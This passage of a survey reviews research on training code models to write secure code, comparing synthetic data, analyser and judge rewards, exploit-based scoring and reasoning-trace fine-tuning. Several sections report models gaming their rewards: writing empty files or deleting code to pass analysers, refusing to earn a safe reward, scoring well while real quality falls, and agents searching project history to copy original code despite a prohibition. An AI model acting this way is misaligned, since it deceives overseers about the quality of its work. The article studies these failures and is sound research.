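Other models gained less. ProSec lowered the flagged share of Phi-4-mini's outputs from 53% to 45%, and Chae and colleagues at best raised the number of clean programs from CodeGen-16B from 22 to 25.

Generated examples can cover flaws for which real fixes are hard to find. SVEN and SafeCoder had no examples of log injection, but HexaCoder's generated data has 178. After training on this data, CodeGen-2B produced 9 outputs in which CodeQL found log injection, down from 50, and 8 with cross-site scripting, down from 80. CodeGen-2B is a weak model from 2022, but the result suggests that log injection persists because training data contains too few examples of the defence, not because the defence is hard to learn.

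DiSCo's breadth also seems to help models avoid flaws outside the training data. Saqib and colleagues removed every type of flaw that appeared in two of their tests from the training set, then trained StarCoder2 on the rest. Analysers flagged 17% of its valid outputs on one of those tests, compared with 11% after training on the full set and 56% before training. SafeCoder's training generalised much less well to flaws it hadn't covered. But MITRE's categories overlap, so some of the flaws treated as new may have closely resembled ones still in the training data.

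Training on real fixes still worked better against SQL injection. SafeCoder eliminated the flaw from StarCoder2's outputs in the same tests, while training on DiSCo did not. SafeCoder's data has many hand-checked repairs of this flaw, so a moderate number of accurate examples may help more than broad coverage when the goal is to prevent one specific flaw.

The trained StarCoder2 also did better than its teacher, GPT-4o. On the same test, analysers flagged 53% of GPT-4o's outputs, even though the prompt mentioned security. The student could do better because GPT-4o had an exact description of the flaw when it wrote the training examples, and analysers checked its work. GPT-4o is still the better programmer, solving 88% of ordinary problems compared with StarCoder2's 39%. A more capable model may also write fuller programs, which give an analyser more to flag.

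### What the checker misses

In this recipe, a program counts as secure if the analyser finds nothing, so any mistake that the analyser has no rule for stays in the "secure" examples. The tests often miss the same mistakes, as they did for SafeCoder. HexaCoder and the Chae study used CodeQL both to select training examples and to judge the results, and ProSec used CyberSecEval's analyser for both.

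A program can also pass the scan because it doesn't do the task. Xu and colleagues give the example of a request for a program that lists the files in a folder the user chooses. A model might write one that always lists the same example folder. An attacker can't misuse this program because it ignores the user's input, but a model can't learn a defence from it either. Xu and colleagues therefore paired flawed programs with repairs of those same programs instead of simply collecting attempts that passed the scan.

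The secure version in their illustration would crash because it passes a list to Python's `os.system`, which accepts only a string. The list belongs in `subprocess.run`. A reader can easily see what the researchers meant, but an analyser that never runs the code could miss the same mistake when screening training examples.

Secure-Instruct took the most precautions. For the pairs, both analysers had to report the same flaw before a program counted as vulnerable, which reduces false alarms. It also excludes flaws that either analyser misses, and 19 of the 44 types dropped out entirely. The secure-first version can instead let flaws through, because a program passes automatically if neither tool has a rule for its flaw. The researchers also read 291 of the trained models' outputs that CodeQL had passed, and judged all of them secure.

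More importantly, they ran CWEval's exploit tests, which don't depend on an analyser. Training on the secure programs raised CodeLlama-7B's secure-and-working rate from 8.9% to 22.9%, and Mistral-7B's from 12.5% to 18.3%. The other two models hardly changed. StarCoder-1B went from 6.1% to 7.4%, and CodeGen2-7B went from 7.4% to 7.5%, although it had appeared to improve by eight points on the analyser-based test.

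### When the teacher gets it wrong

GPT-4o was told which flaw to avoid when it wrote the secure programs for DiSCo, yet CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of them. Some still had the original flaw, and some had another that wasn't in the prompt. Saqib and colleagues sent the analysers' warnings back to GPT-4o and asked for a revision, which reduced the share to 12.7%. Two more rounds lowered it to 9.4%, but the code became needlessly elaborate.

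The extra rounds of revision made the training data worse overall. StarCoder2 solved 38.9% of ordinary problems after training on programs revised once, but only 36.5% after training on programs revised three times, and its code was also slightly less secure. Deleting the 12.7% of programs that still had warnings made no real difference to security and lowered the score on ordinary problems by a point, so the researchers kept those programs. Some of the warnings may have been false alarms, or the useful parts of the programs may have outweighed the faults.

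Even with a single revision, the trained models showed some of this tendency. When Saqib and colleagues read the failed outputs, they found extra error handling and roundabout replacements for simple functions. Analysers seldom flag redundant checks, so the teacher gets no feedback that would lead it to omit them.

### Repairs that break the program

A repair that removes a flaw can also change what the program does. HexaCoder's paper shows a C function that reads a number and doubles it. If the number is too large, the result doesn't fit in the memory reserved for it. GPT-4's repair checks for this and, when it happens, prints a message and ends the program. That may be right for a small tool that one person runs, but in a server it would let any user shut down the service by entering a large number. Hajipour and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a repaired program does the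 same job as the original. They rejected empty answers and tested the trained models on HumanEval, where scores barely changed.

Such tests can miss the damage because they consist of short puzzles that rarely need defensive code. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared ProSec with their own method, scoring security and function on the same tasks. ProSec raised the share of CodeLlama-7B's CyberSecEval outputs that passed the security check from 64% to 77%. But the average score for function, assigned by another language model, fell from 36 to 14 out of 100. A combined score, which credits function only if the output is also secure, fell from 21 to 10. Yet the share of ordinary problems that CodeLlama-7B solved at the first attempt stayed at 26%. The researchers had a rival method to promote, and a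 language model is an imperfect judge of whether code works, but a drop in function this large is hard to dismiss.

The rule-based repairs carry a similar risk. A rule can insert `if (ptr == NULL) return;` after any request for memory, regardless of whether returning there is right for the rest of the program. Chae and colleagues recorded only whether the trained models' outputs compiled and passed CodeQL, which they say can't show whether the programs work. Of the best model's 68 outputs, 43 compiled and passed, 11 compiled but had a flaw, and 14 didn't compile.

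Secure-Instruct mixed ordinary coding examples with its pairs to preserve the models' ability to write working code, but this helped only some models. CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B solved more HumanEval problems after training on the pairs, while CodeGen2-7B's score fell from 15.3% to 8.1% and StarCoder-1B's from 11.7% to 6.7%.

### From short programs to real projects

Invented tasks tend to be small. ProSec limits them to code that fits in 100 lines, and Secure-Instruct's programs average about 50 lines because its prompts ask for code that is easy to understand. In programs this short, the untrusted input is often a few lines from the code where it does harm. In a large project, the two may be in different files, and the model first has to find out where the data comes from.

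In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built larger tasks from real projects. They removed features in which developers had once fixed a vulnerability and asked a coding agent to write them again. The 679 tasks come from 344 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects and cover 177 types of flaw. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much stronger model than the one being trained, attempted the tasks with a reminder or a hint about security. The researchers kept only solutions that passed both functional and security tests.

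A model wrote the security tests, which attack the finished feature and check whether the attack succeeds. For cross-site scripting, a solution passes if no script can run in the page, however the programmer prevented it. The tests developers had written for the original fix often checked for that particular fix. Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same solutions. Each kind caught over 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but the developers' tests wrongly rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the model's tests. The true error rates could be higher, because the researchers assumed the verdict was correct whenever both kinds of test agreed.

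The agents could also cheat by finding and using the original code. In an earlier experiment with SusVibes, the collection of security-sensitive tasks from existing projects, agents did this in 16% of 5,174 runs, mostly by searching the project's history, even though the prompt had forbidden it. A model trained on such solutions would learn to look up the answer, so Wang and colleagues removed the history and other copies of the code from their tasks.

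They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on the successful solutions:

| | Python, 186 tasks | JavaScript and TypeScript, 82 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working, before training | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Working, after training | 28.0% | 36.6% |
| Secure and working, before training | 2.1% | 0% |
| Secure and working, after training | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Secure and working, GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | 18.3% |

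In Python, the model solved 52 tasks after training, up from 24, and 11 of those solutions were secure, up from 4. The share of working solutions that were secure rose only from 17% to 21%, so most of the gain in secure solutions came from better programming in general. In the other two languages, none of 10 working solutions were secure before training and 7 of 30 were secure afterwards, which is more encouraging, though the numbers are small.

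The small model's working solutions were about as likely to be secure as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it produced far fewer of them. Tasks of this kind also reintroduce the need for real fixes, because each one starts from a vulnerability that somebody has already found and repaired.

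## Can automatic scoring replace examples?

All the methods so far need a person or a model to write secure programs for the trained model to copy. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because it trains the model using scores for its own answers. Developers instead need tasks where the model could introduce a security flaw, and a scoring method that detects it. Reinforcement learning looks promising for security because current models can often write the secure version of a function but do so only some of the time.

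### Adding function and security together

The score usually has two parts. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, write it as

R = α R_func + β R_sec

where R_func measures how well the program does its task, R_sec falls when an analyser reports flaws, and α and β are weights. They set α to 0.6 and β to 0.4, and used Bandit as the analyser.

The experiment didn't test whether the security term works. It compared four versions of a small model on 20 competition problems each, and Bandit found nothing in any of the 80 programs, including those from the version without reinforcement learning, so R_sec was 1 throughout and couldn't distinguish the versions. Competition programs mostly read and print numbers, which leaves little room for a flaw. Most of these programs failed to parse, but the formula still gives a program that doesn't parse 0.4 for security. Only one program passed any tests.

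Adding the two parts can also reward the wrong program. Suppose a task asks for a page that lists users and lets visitors choose the column to sort by. A placeholder won't work here, so a secure program checks the name against a fixed list. With invented weights of 0.5 each and invented test results, three possible programs would score as follows:

| Program | Tests passed | Free of the flaw | Reward |
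|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts, but pastes the column name into the query | 10 of 10 | No | 0.50 |
| Leaves out sorting | 7 of 10 | Yes | 0.85 |
| Sorts, and checks the column name | 10 of 10 | Yes | 1.00 |

The last program scores highest, but the model can learn from it only after writing it. If all its attempts are of the first two kinds, training makes it more likely to leave out sorting. With weights of 0.8 for function and 0.2 for security, the flawed program scores 0.80 and the incomplete one 0.76, so training makes the flaw more likely instead. The incomplete program scores higher whenever β is greater than α times the share of tests it fails.

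Developers could instead reward only programs that pass every test and have no flaw. But the first two programs would then both score 0, and the model would learn nothing from the task until it happened to write the third.

### Models that write nothing

An empty file has no vulnerabilities, and several teams found that their models discovered this. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, at first rewarded a model only for passing an analyser, and it learned to write empty programs or bare comments. They then added functional tests to the reward and compared the options on 164 Python tasks that they had kept out of training:

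| Reward for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Works | Passes the analyser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Functional tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% |
| Analyser only | 34% | 84% | 29% |
| Functional tests and analyser | 76% | 83% | 62% |

On a second set of 85 database tasks, training with functional tests alone cut the share of programs that passed the analyser from 88% to 6%. Functional tests don't discourage pasted queries, so developers who train a model only to write working code could make its code less secure without noticing. With both rewards, every program in this set passed the analyser and 86% also worked.

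The researchers used an analyser they had built themselves both to train the models and to grade them. The training and test tasks also came from the same collections, so some of the gain probably comes from learning what answers to those tasks should look like.

### An analyser as the scorer

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of tasks for *PurpCode*. They gathered about 92,000 pieces of code from a vulnerability database, research datasets and a model that wrote code breaking particular security rules. Amazon's analyser, CodeGuru, confirmed flaws in only 7,288 of them, covering 90 types of flaw. A language model then turned these into 69,000 requests likely to lead to similar flaws.

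Training had two stages. In the first, the model received a request and the relevant security rules, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers kept answers that passed their checks and fine-tuned the model on them, so that it would recall the rules by itself. The second stage was reinforcement learning on the security requests, mixed with ordinary coding problems, questions about security and requests for help with attacks.

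CodeGuru scored the code, and this model also learned that writing no code always counts as "secure". Liu and colleagues responded by giving secure code a reward of 1, a refusal without code 0.8, and flawed code 0. They kept some reward for refusing because the model should turn down malicious requests. But 0.8 is generous, because on the security tasks alone, a model whose code passes less than 80% of the time would get a higher average reward by always refusing.

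The other tasks discouraged this, because a language model penalised needless refusals. Given 589 harmless requests containing security-related words, the 14-billion-parameter version answered 97% with code that passed CodeGuru, up from 84%. A bigger weakness is that the reward for security tasks didn't depend on whether the code worked; functional tests covered only the ordinary coding problems.

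### A trained judge as the scorer

Wu and colleagues replaced the analyser with a language model trained to spot vulnerabilities. They argue that analysers cover too few types of flaw, take too long to check thousands of answers at each training step, and often need code that compiles. Their system, SecCoderX, bases its tasks on two collections of real vulnerabilities. For each flawed function, a model describes several projects where such code might occur and writes a task for each. This produced 24,000 tasks in five languages.

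Each task is labeled with the type of flaw it is likely to produce, and the judge checks only for that type. This is easier than searching for any flaw, but the judge still makes many mistakes. Across four test sets, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 67.9%. The sources mostly pair flawed code with repairs, so probably half the programs were vulnerable. If so, the judge wrongly flagged more than half of the secure ones, and flagging every program would have given an F1 score of 66.7%.

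Functional tests for 24,000 tasks would have been expensive, so Wu and colleagues compared each answer with the program that the model had written before training. The full reward is

r = format + V + L + V × L × (1 + S)

*V* is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. *L* is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one. It falls to −2 for larger changes, except that moderate cuts get a smaller penalty. *S* measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted answer earns 1 point.

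A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 7.6, a flawed program of normal length scores 2, and an empty one scores −3. This scoring makes deleting everything a bad strategy, but it doesn't prevent the omission in the sorting example. A program that drops a quarter of its lines still gets the full length reward and scores 7.4 with a similarity of 0.7.

### Rewarding individual tokens

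A single score for a whole program doesn't show the model which lines were responsible for it. Quan and colleagues tried to fix this with a training method called SRCode. Its data comes from Vul2Safe, their process for having a model repair real vulnerabilities. Vul2Safe started with 3,289 C and C++ samples covering 14 types of flaw. CodeQL checked the repairs, and people inspected a sample.

In each of the resulting 2,500 tasks, the model finds a flaw, repairs one, or writes secure code from a request. The first two kinds are for fine-tuning and the third is for reinforcement learning. After the model writes a program, a teacher model marks the tokens that implement a defence, and the method gives each of them a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, it sets a penalty based on their number and severity, which the method spreads evenly over all the tokens. The method adds the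 bonuses and the penalty to an ordinary reward for the whole program.

In `find_user`, the bonus would go to the placeholder and the separately sent name, not to the function's first line. But a redundant length check would presumably get a bonus too if the teacher classed it as a defence. The method also depends on the teacher's security knowledge, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Gains and costs

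The three systems trained different models and used different parts of CWEval, the benchmark with exploit tests, so the changes within each row matter more than the differences between rows:

| | Scorer | CWEval, secure and working | Ordinary coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCode, 14 billion parameters | CodeGuru | Python: 48% to 52% | 79.9% to 82.4%; 68.5% to 66.4% |
| SecCoderX, 7 billion | Trained judge | Five languages: 32.9% to 34.3%, with partial credit for function | 79.9% to 82.7%; 65.0% to 67.5% |
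| SRCode, 7 billion | Teacher model | C and C++: 28.9% to 38.5%; Python: 45.0% to 54.2% | 65.9% to 69.5%; 64.8% both times |

None of the systems did much harm to ordinary coding performance. PurpCode lost two points on one of its two tests, and the other scores held steady or rose.

The security gains are less impressive than the analyser results suggest. On a benchmark scored with CodeQL, the share of PurpCode's outputs judged secure rose from 40% to 98%. Its CWEval score rose by only four points, probably a single task, since every Python score in that comparison is a multiple of 4%. The first training stage produced all of that gain, and reinforcement learning added nothing. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model with SafeCoder, it also reached 98% on the CodeQL benchmark, but its CWEval score fell to 20%.

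The gain of about 10% that Wu and colleagues report is relative to the starting score. Averaged over two benchmarks, the three models they trained gained 2 to 3.5 percentage points, and CodeLlama-7B's CWEval score fell slightly. The judge was useful despite being inaccurate, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost most of the improvement when the judge's part of the reward was removed. Random errors can partly cancel out over thousands of answers, as long as secure programs score higher on average.

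Quan and colleagues report the largest gain, and the token rewards seem to have been essential. On the C and C++ tasks, fine-tuning alone raised the secure-and-working rate from 28.9% to 32.7%. Adding reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward lowered it to 30.8%, and adding the token rewards as well raised it to 38.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B improved by only about two points.

### The Nova AI Challenge

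In Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge, five university teams trained code models to write secure code and refuse to help with attacks, while five other teams tried to make those models fail. The PurpCode team won the defenders' prize. *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues, describes the experience of another defending team, from Carnegie Mellon University.

They report that models trained with the standard sequence of fine-tuning followed by preference training had difficulty producing secure code. They think these models learn the rules only indirectly, rely on superficial patterns, and write token by token without a chance to revise. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning needs answers that are expensive to produce and generalises poorly to unfamiliar situations. These judgements come from a contest where attackers kept adapting, and they don't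 rule out preference training elsewhere. Training on ProSec's preference pairs did reduce the number of flaws an analyser found.

Naik and colleagues added a refiner, a second model that rewrites the first model's code. They fine-tuned it on 32,000 pairs of flawed and repaired programs, plus 3,000 secure programs that it should leave alone. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using CodeGuru as the main scorer. When tested on flawed programs from the third tournament, the fine-tuned refiner removed all the flaws CodeGuru could detect from 46% of them, and the version with reinforcement learning did so for 85%. Reinforcement learning also stopped the refiner from breaking working programs in a test of ordinary coding, where the fine-tuned version had lowered the score by 1.2 points.

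The team needed several attempts to design the reward. With the first version, the refiner learned to delete all the code. The team then rewarded similarity to a reference repair, but this penalised other valid repairs and learning stalled. Next, they had a language model rate how thorough each repair was and whether it preserved the program's function. The refiner's answers grew so long that some timed out during a tournament. A length penalty fixed this, and the team warns that without one, a few lines of code could grow to hundreds in an attempt to make them more secure.

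When the team used reinforcement learning on the first model, the model also could learn nothing from 87.5% of the prompts, because every attempt at a given prompt received the same score. A large set of tasks may therefore provide much less training signal than its size suggests. Liu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by drawing more prompts whenever the previous batch contained few useful ones.

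### Which scorer is hardest to fool?

Analysers take little computing and give consistent results, but they catch only flaws they have rules for. CodeGuru has 131 documented checks for Python, and Liu and colleagues could scan thousands of programs in under a minute by bundling them. A language model can judge any code fragment in any programming language, though each judgement takes more computing and is less predictable. Exploit tests give stronger evidence, but somebody has to write an attack for each task.

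*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that tries to automate the exploit tests. A language model writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs. The scripts don't specify the expected result. A separate program checks a record of each run for signs of a successful attack, using 21 rules that cover 33 types of flaw. It also rejects scripts that fake a success, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to attack.

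The researchers trained models on 655 tasks with six different security rewards, always combined with the same functional tests. They then ran the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which none of the rewards had used, on 164 other tasks:

| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
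| FALCON's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Analyser and learned judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Analyser and attacks | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Learned judge and attacks | 52.0% | 77.3% |

These figures are the shares of outputs that were both secure and working. With the analyser or the learned judge alone, the smaller model's reward kept rising late in training while its real performance fell, so it was learning to score well rather than to write better code. Combining the two scorers didn't help, but adding attacks to either one did, presumably because code written to score well can still fail when somebody runs it.

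Yao and colleagues had found the opposite on the same tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with their analyser wrote secure, working code 62% of the time, compared with 32% for one trained with the benchmark's security tests. But they also used the analyser to judge whether code was secure, which favoured the model trained with it. The comparison by Le and colleagues is more convincing because it used separate tests, although those tests also run the program, which makes them more like FALCON than like an analyser.

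A model can exploit a weak scorer even without training. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its CWEval solutions over five rounds, using feedback from one scorer at a time:

| Source of feedback | Change in share the scorer accepted | Change in secure-and-working rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
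| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

As the last row shows, automatically written exploit tests can be wrong even though they run the program, because the model may have been wrong about what the correct result is. Asking a narrower question helps. GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict for 61% of programs when it read the code and 88% when it read a record of an attack. FALCON's fixed rules were right about 97.5% of the time. However, this experiment supplied suitable attacks, so it didn't test whether FALCON could find them.

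During training, FALCON reused a fixed set of attacks that a model had written after seeing the untrained model's solutions. Le and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach a model to resist only those attacks. A program also gets the full security reward if no attack succeeds, even if none of the attacks was suitable. The researchers chose this rule because false alarms would push the model toward excessive defences, but the reward does not directly penalise needless checks.

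### Starting without examples

Reinforcement learning can work without example answers. Yao and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on the benchmark's reference solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 62% with reinforcement learning and 46% with fine-tuning. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did better with fine-tuning, reaching 46% compared with 40% for reinforcement learning, probably because a model that weak rarely writes an answer worth rewarding.

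Examples still help when the method depends on behaviour that the model doesn't yet show. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was ineffective without the first stage because the original model couldn't produce good reasoning about security. In SRCode, skipping the fine-tuning stage lowered the secure-and-working rate for C and C++ from 38.5% to 34.6%.

Automatic scoring still needs tasks for the model to attempt. PurpCode, SecCoderX and SRCode all built theirs largely from code with known flaws, so errors and gaps in vulnerability collections can still affect training. A wrong label does less damage than it would when training on examples, because the model never copies the supposedly secure version. But if a collection has no cases of missing authorisation, the tasks built from it will rarely require the model to check users' permissions.

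## Can a model learn when extra checks are needed?

To place security checks well, a model has to account for attackers without being reminded. It also has to recognize from the program whether a check is necessary or pointless. Researchers have made more progress on the first ability than on the second.

### Models that know better

Models often don't use defences that they can identify. In Kabanov's study, some described the right defence in their planning notes and then left it out of the code. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar gap in older models. When five models reviewed their own code, they found 70 of 89 flaws, or 79%, yet asking for secure code from the start improved results by only 4 percentage points on average. The 79% may slightly overstate how well they find flaws, because a model that flagged every program as flawed would have scored 100%.

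Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, asked QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page. The model put the name straight into the page, which allows cross-site scripting. When they added a reminder to write secure code, its reasoning covered security, but the code only stripped the spaces around the name, which stops no attack. The reminder did not lead the model to identify which attack was possible on a web page.

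### What a reminder costs

A security prompt can also make a model worse at ordinary programming. Wang and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems where security hardly matters. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model, solved 73.1% of them without the prompt and 69.0% with it, a drop of 4.1 points. In the paper's results table, o3, another older model, fell from 59.4% to 52.3%, a drop of 7.1 points, though the text reports a drop of 6.2.

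The effect on general coding performance varies between models. Among four open-weight reasoning models, the same kind of reminder changed LiveCodeBench scores by between +1.2 and −5.8 points. Each model attempted each problem only once, so some of this variation is probably chance. On CWEval, the benchmark with exploit tests, the reminder raised the share of answers that were both secure and working by 1.5 to 5.9 points for three of the models and lowered it by 5.1 points for the fourth.

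### Training with the prompt taken away

SecPI tries to make a model reason about security by default, in three steps.

The researchers started with KodCode-V1, a general collection of about 487,000 machine-written programming problems. They took a tenth of it and had a small language model pick out the problems where a plausible solution could contain a vulnerability. This left 1,327 problems, all with solutions in Python. They cover 78 types of flaw according to the paper's main text, but 100 according to its appendix. The most common are functions that can call themselves without limit and path traversal. The data was inexpensive because nobody had to collect real vulnerabilities or write security tasks.

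A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, then solved each problem once. Its long prompt included instructions to list the CWEs that might apply, draft working code, and analyse and revise the draft. In the paper's illustration, the teacher classes one type of flaw as relevant and another as probably irrelevant, so the trace can record why a defence is absent.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the student model on the task, the teacher's reasoning and the teacher's code, but left out the long prompt. Training minimised

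−log *p*(reasoning, code | task)

although the teacher had written both after reading the prompt as well as the task. The student thus learned to begin a security analysis after an ordinary request. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole process cost less than $100, about half of it for the traces and half for training.

The researchers also tried listing the exact flaws to avoid in the teacher's prompt. This prompt worked best for an untrained model, but the traces the teacher produced with it were much worse for training. The teacher treated the listed flaws as requirements and skipped the search for them, so the traces gave the student no examples of how to search.

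### What QwQ gained and gave up

After training, QwQ's secure-and-working rate on CWEval rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. The published rates also imply how many of its other outputs worked but had the flaw, and how many didn't work at all:

| QwQ 32B | Works, secure | Works, has the flaw | Doesn't work | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security prompt | 48.2% | 35.6% | 16.2% | 59.4% |
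| Short reminder | 54.1% | 27.7% | 18.2% | 57.6% |
| SecPI's long prompt, no training | 60.7% | 17.5% | 21.8% | 59.4% |
| SecPI training, no prompt | 62.2% | 8.9% | 28.9% | 52.6% |

Training cut the share of outputs that worked but had security flaws by three quarters. The share that were both working and secure rose by only about half as many percentage points, because the share that didn't work rose by almost 13 points.

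The score on ordinary problems fell by 6.8 points, about as much as o3 lost when given a reminder. The paper calls this the largest drop, but its table shows a loss of 7.0 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The other two models gained 1.5 and 2.1 points, so SecPI preserved ordinary coding ability in two of the four models.

On CWEval, the long prompt alone helped QwQ almost as much as training did, and it didn't lower the model's LiveCodeBench score. Developers who control the prompt might prefer this option, though they would have to send the long prompt with every request. Training had a clearer advantage for the other three models, beating the long prompt by 2.5 to 6.0 points on CWEval.

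The gains were smaller on BaxBench, where a model has to write a whole backend. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on the benchmark's unusual format, because the original models scored too low for a useful comparison. SecPI then raised QwQ's secure-and-working rate from 18.4% to 22.0% (the abstract gives the starting rate as 18.2%). The average gain across the four models was 2.3 points. Better security alone could not have raised QwQ's rate above about 29%, the share of its backends that worked before the security training.

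### What carries over to new flaws

The training problems were all in Python, but the models also improved in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. In those languages, QwQ's rate of producing code that was both secure and working rose by 14.0 points, and the other models' rates rose by 4.5 to 6.1 points.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether training on one kind of flaw helps with another. They trained QwQ only on problems about injection, where untrusted data becomes part of a command or a page, and tested it on memory flaws. They also did the reverse. A clear success would be important because SafeCoder had generalised poorly to flaws outside its training data.

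The results table can't be right as printed. For memory flaws, it gives a secure-and-working rate of 73.3% and says that 51.3% of working outputs were secure. Both figures count the programs that are secure and work, but the first divides by all outputs and the second only by working ones, so the first can't be higher. The results for the other direction have the same problem. The numbers make sense if the scores were swapped between the two rows but the reported changes were left in place. On that reading, training on injection flaws raised the secure-and-working rate for memory flaws from 42.4% to 51.3%, and training on memory flaws raised the rate for injection flaws from 44.0% to 68.8%. The table gives the improvement for memory flaws as 8.9 points, but the abstract gives it as 9.9.

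Either figure would be a real improvement, but two further experiments suggest that QwQ mainly learned to look for places where defences were needed. In one, the researchers trained QwQ on KodCode problems that their filter had classified as irrelevant to security, using the same long prompt for the teacher. Its CWEval score still rose by 7.6 points. In the other, they trained QwQ on its own prompted traces instead of DeepSeek R1's, and it gained 8.6 points, more than half of the full improvement. Evidently, QwQ could already write many of the defences before this training.

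That habit is valuable, but it isn't the same as judging when a check is needed. After training, all of QwQ's reasoning traces on CWEval contained at least one word about security, up from 45.5%. Every CWEval task needs a defence, so always considering security is never a mistake there. LiveCodeBench tests whether answers are correct and doesn't penalise unnecessary code. Neither benchmark would reveal a model that repeats the length check in `find_user` when `profile_page` has already done it. The experiment on security-irrelevant problems gives some reason for concern, because it rewarded the student for a security analysis whether or not the task needed one.

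### More talk of security, wherever it belongs

Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, compared tasks where security mattered more and less, but they tested a prompt instead of training. They gave four small code models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) 166 sections from public software requirements documents, for products as different as a password manager and a small game. The models planned the functions for each section, explained their reasoning and wrote C++ code, once with a general prompt and once with an instruction to write secure, defensive code.

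With the security prompt, the share of reasoning steps about topics such as validation and threats rose from 7.1% to 18.1%. It rose by 9.8 points for requirements that mentioned things like passwords or user input and by 11.2 points for the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the prompt added more of this reasoning where it was most needed.

Their code didn't always follow their reasoning either. The share of functions containing a recognisable check rose from 23% to 39%, but at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check had none. The method for detecting checks, a search for patterns in the code, was rough, and most of the generated files were unusable even after two rounds of repair. Larger models would surely do better. Still, the result points to a risk in training on reasoning traces, because a trace can describe a defence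 that the accompanying code lacks.

### Checks that are missing

Several older studies found that models leave checks out of C code. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (Chong et al., 2024) compared GPT-4o's C programs with human ones on 202 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and on a set of standard algorithms. GPT-4o's programs often didn't check array bounds or whether numbers grew too large. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) reports that analysers found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's code than in human code on the LeetCode problems, and 7.1% more on the algorithms. Asking GPT-4o to repair its programs gave inconsistent results and sometimes introduced new flaws.

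These figures don't show how many of the missing checks were needed. LeetCode problems usually state the range of every input, and a solution may rely on those limits. The same function would need checks if it were used in a server that accepts numbers from untrusted users. An analyser that examines only the function gives the same warning in both cases.

Some checks matter regardless of who calls the function. A C program's request for memory can fail, so the program should normally check the result before using it. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a literature review, describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which ChatGPT solved 728 algorithm problems. Missing checks of this kind made up 91.8% of the vulnerabilities the study found.

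A related mistake occurs earlier, when the program calculates how much memory to request. If the calculation overflows, the program gets a much smaller block than it needs and then writes past the end. *Broken by Default* reports that explicitly telling models to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on such tasks. Its explanation is that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks this guard, so models have learned to treat its absence as normal.

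A model can also add a check without fixing the vulnerability. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) describes a program by GPT-4 that adds two numbers typed by the user. When told to avoid vulnerabilities, GPT-4 added a check that rejects input that isn't a whole number, but it did nothing about overflow, which occurs when the sum is too large to store. When told specifically to prevent overflow, it wrote an error message about overflow but still didn't prevent it. Counting checks would have shown an improvement both times.

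### Checks that do nothing, or hide something

Models also add defences that have no purpose. *AIRA* (2026), which proposes a method for inspecting AI-written code, describes blanket error handling as a common pattern. In `find_user`, it might look like this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    try:
        query = "SELECT id, bio FROM users WHERE name = ?"
        return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
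    except Exception:
        return []
```

If the database is down, this version reports that no such user exists. On a profile page, that merely confuses visitors, but elsewhere it could be less safe than a crash. If the site's sign-up page also called `find_user` to see whether a name is free, every name would look free during an outage. If a similar function looked up banned accounts, an outage would let all of them in.

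AIRA suggests that models write such code because a swallowed error looks like success. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed reinforcement learning. This is plausible because a program that crashes usually fails its tests, while one that returns an empty list may pass some. Neither source includes an experiment that settles the cause.

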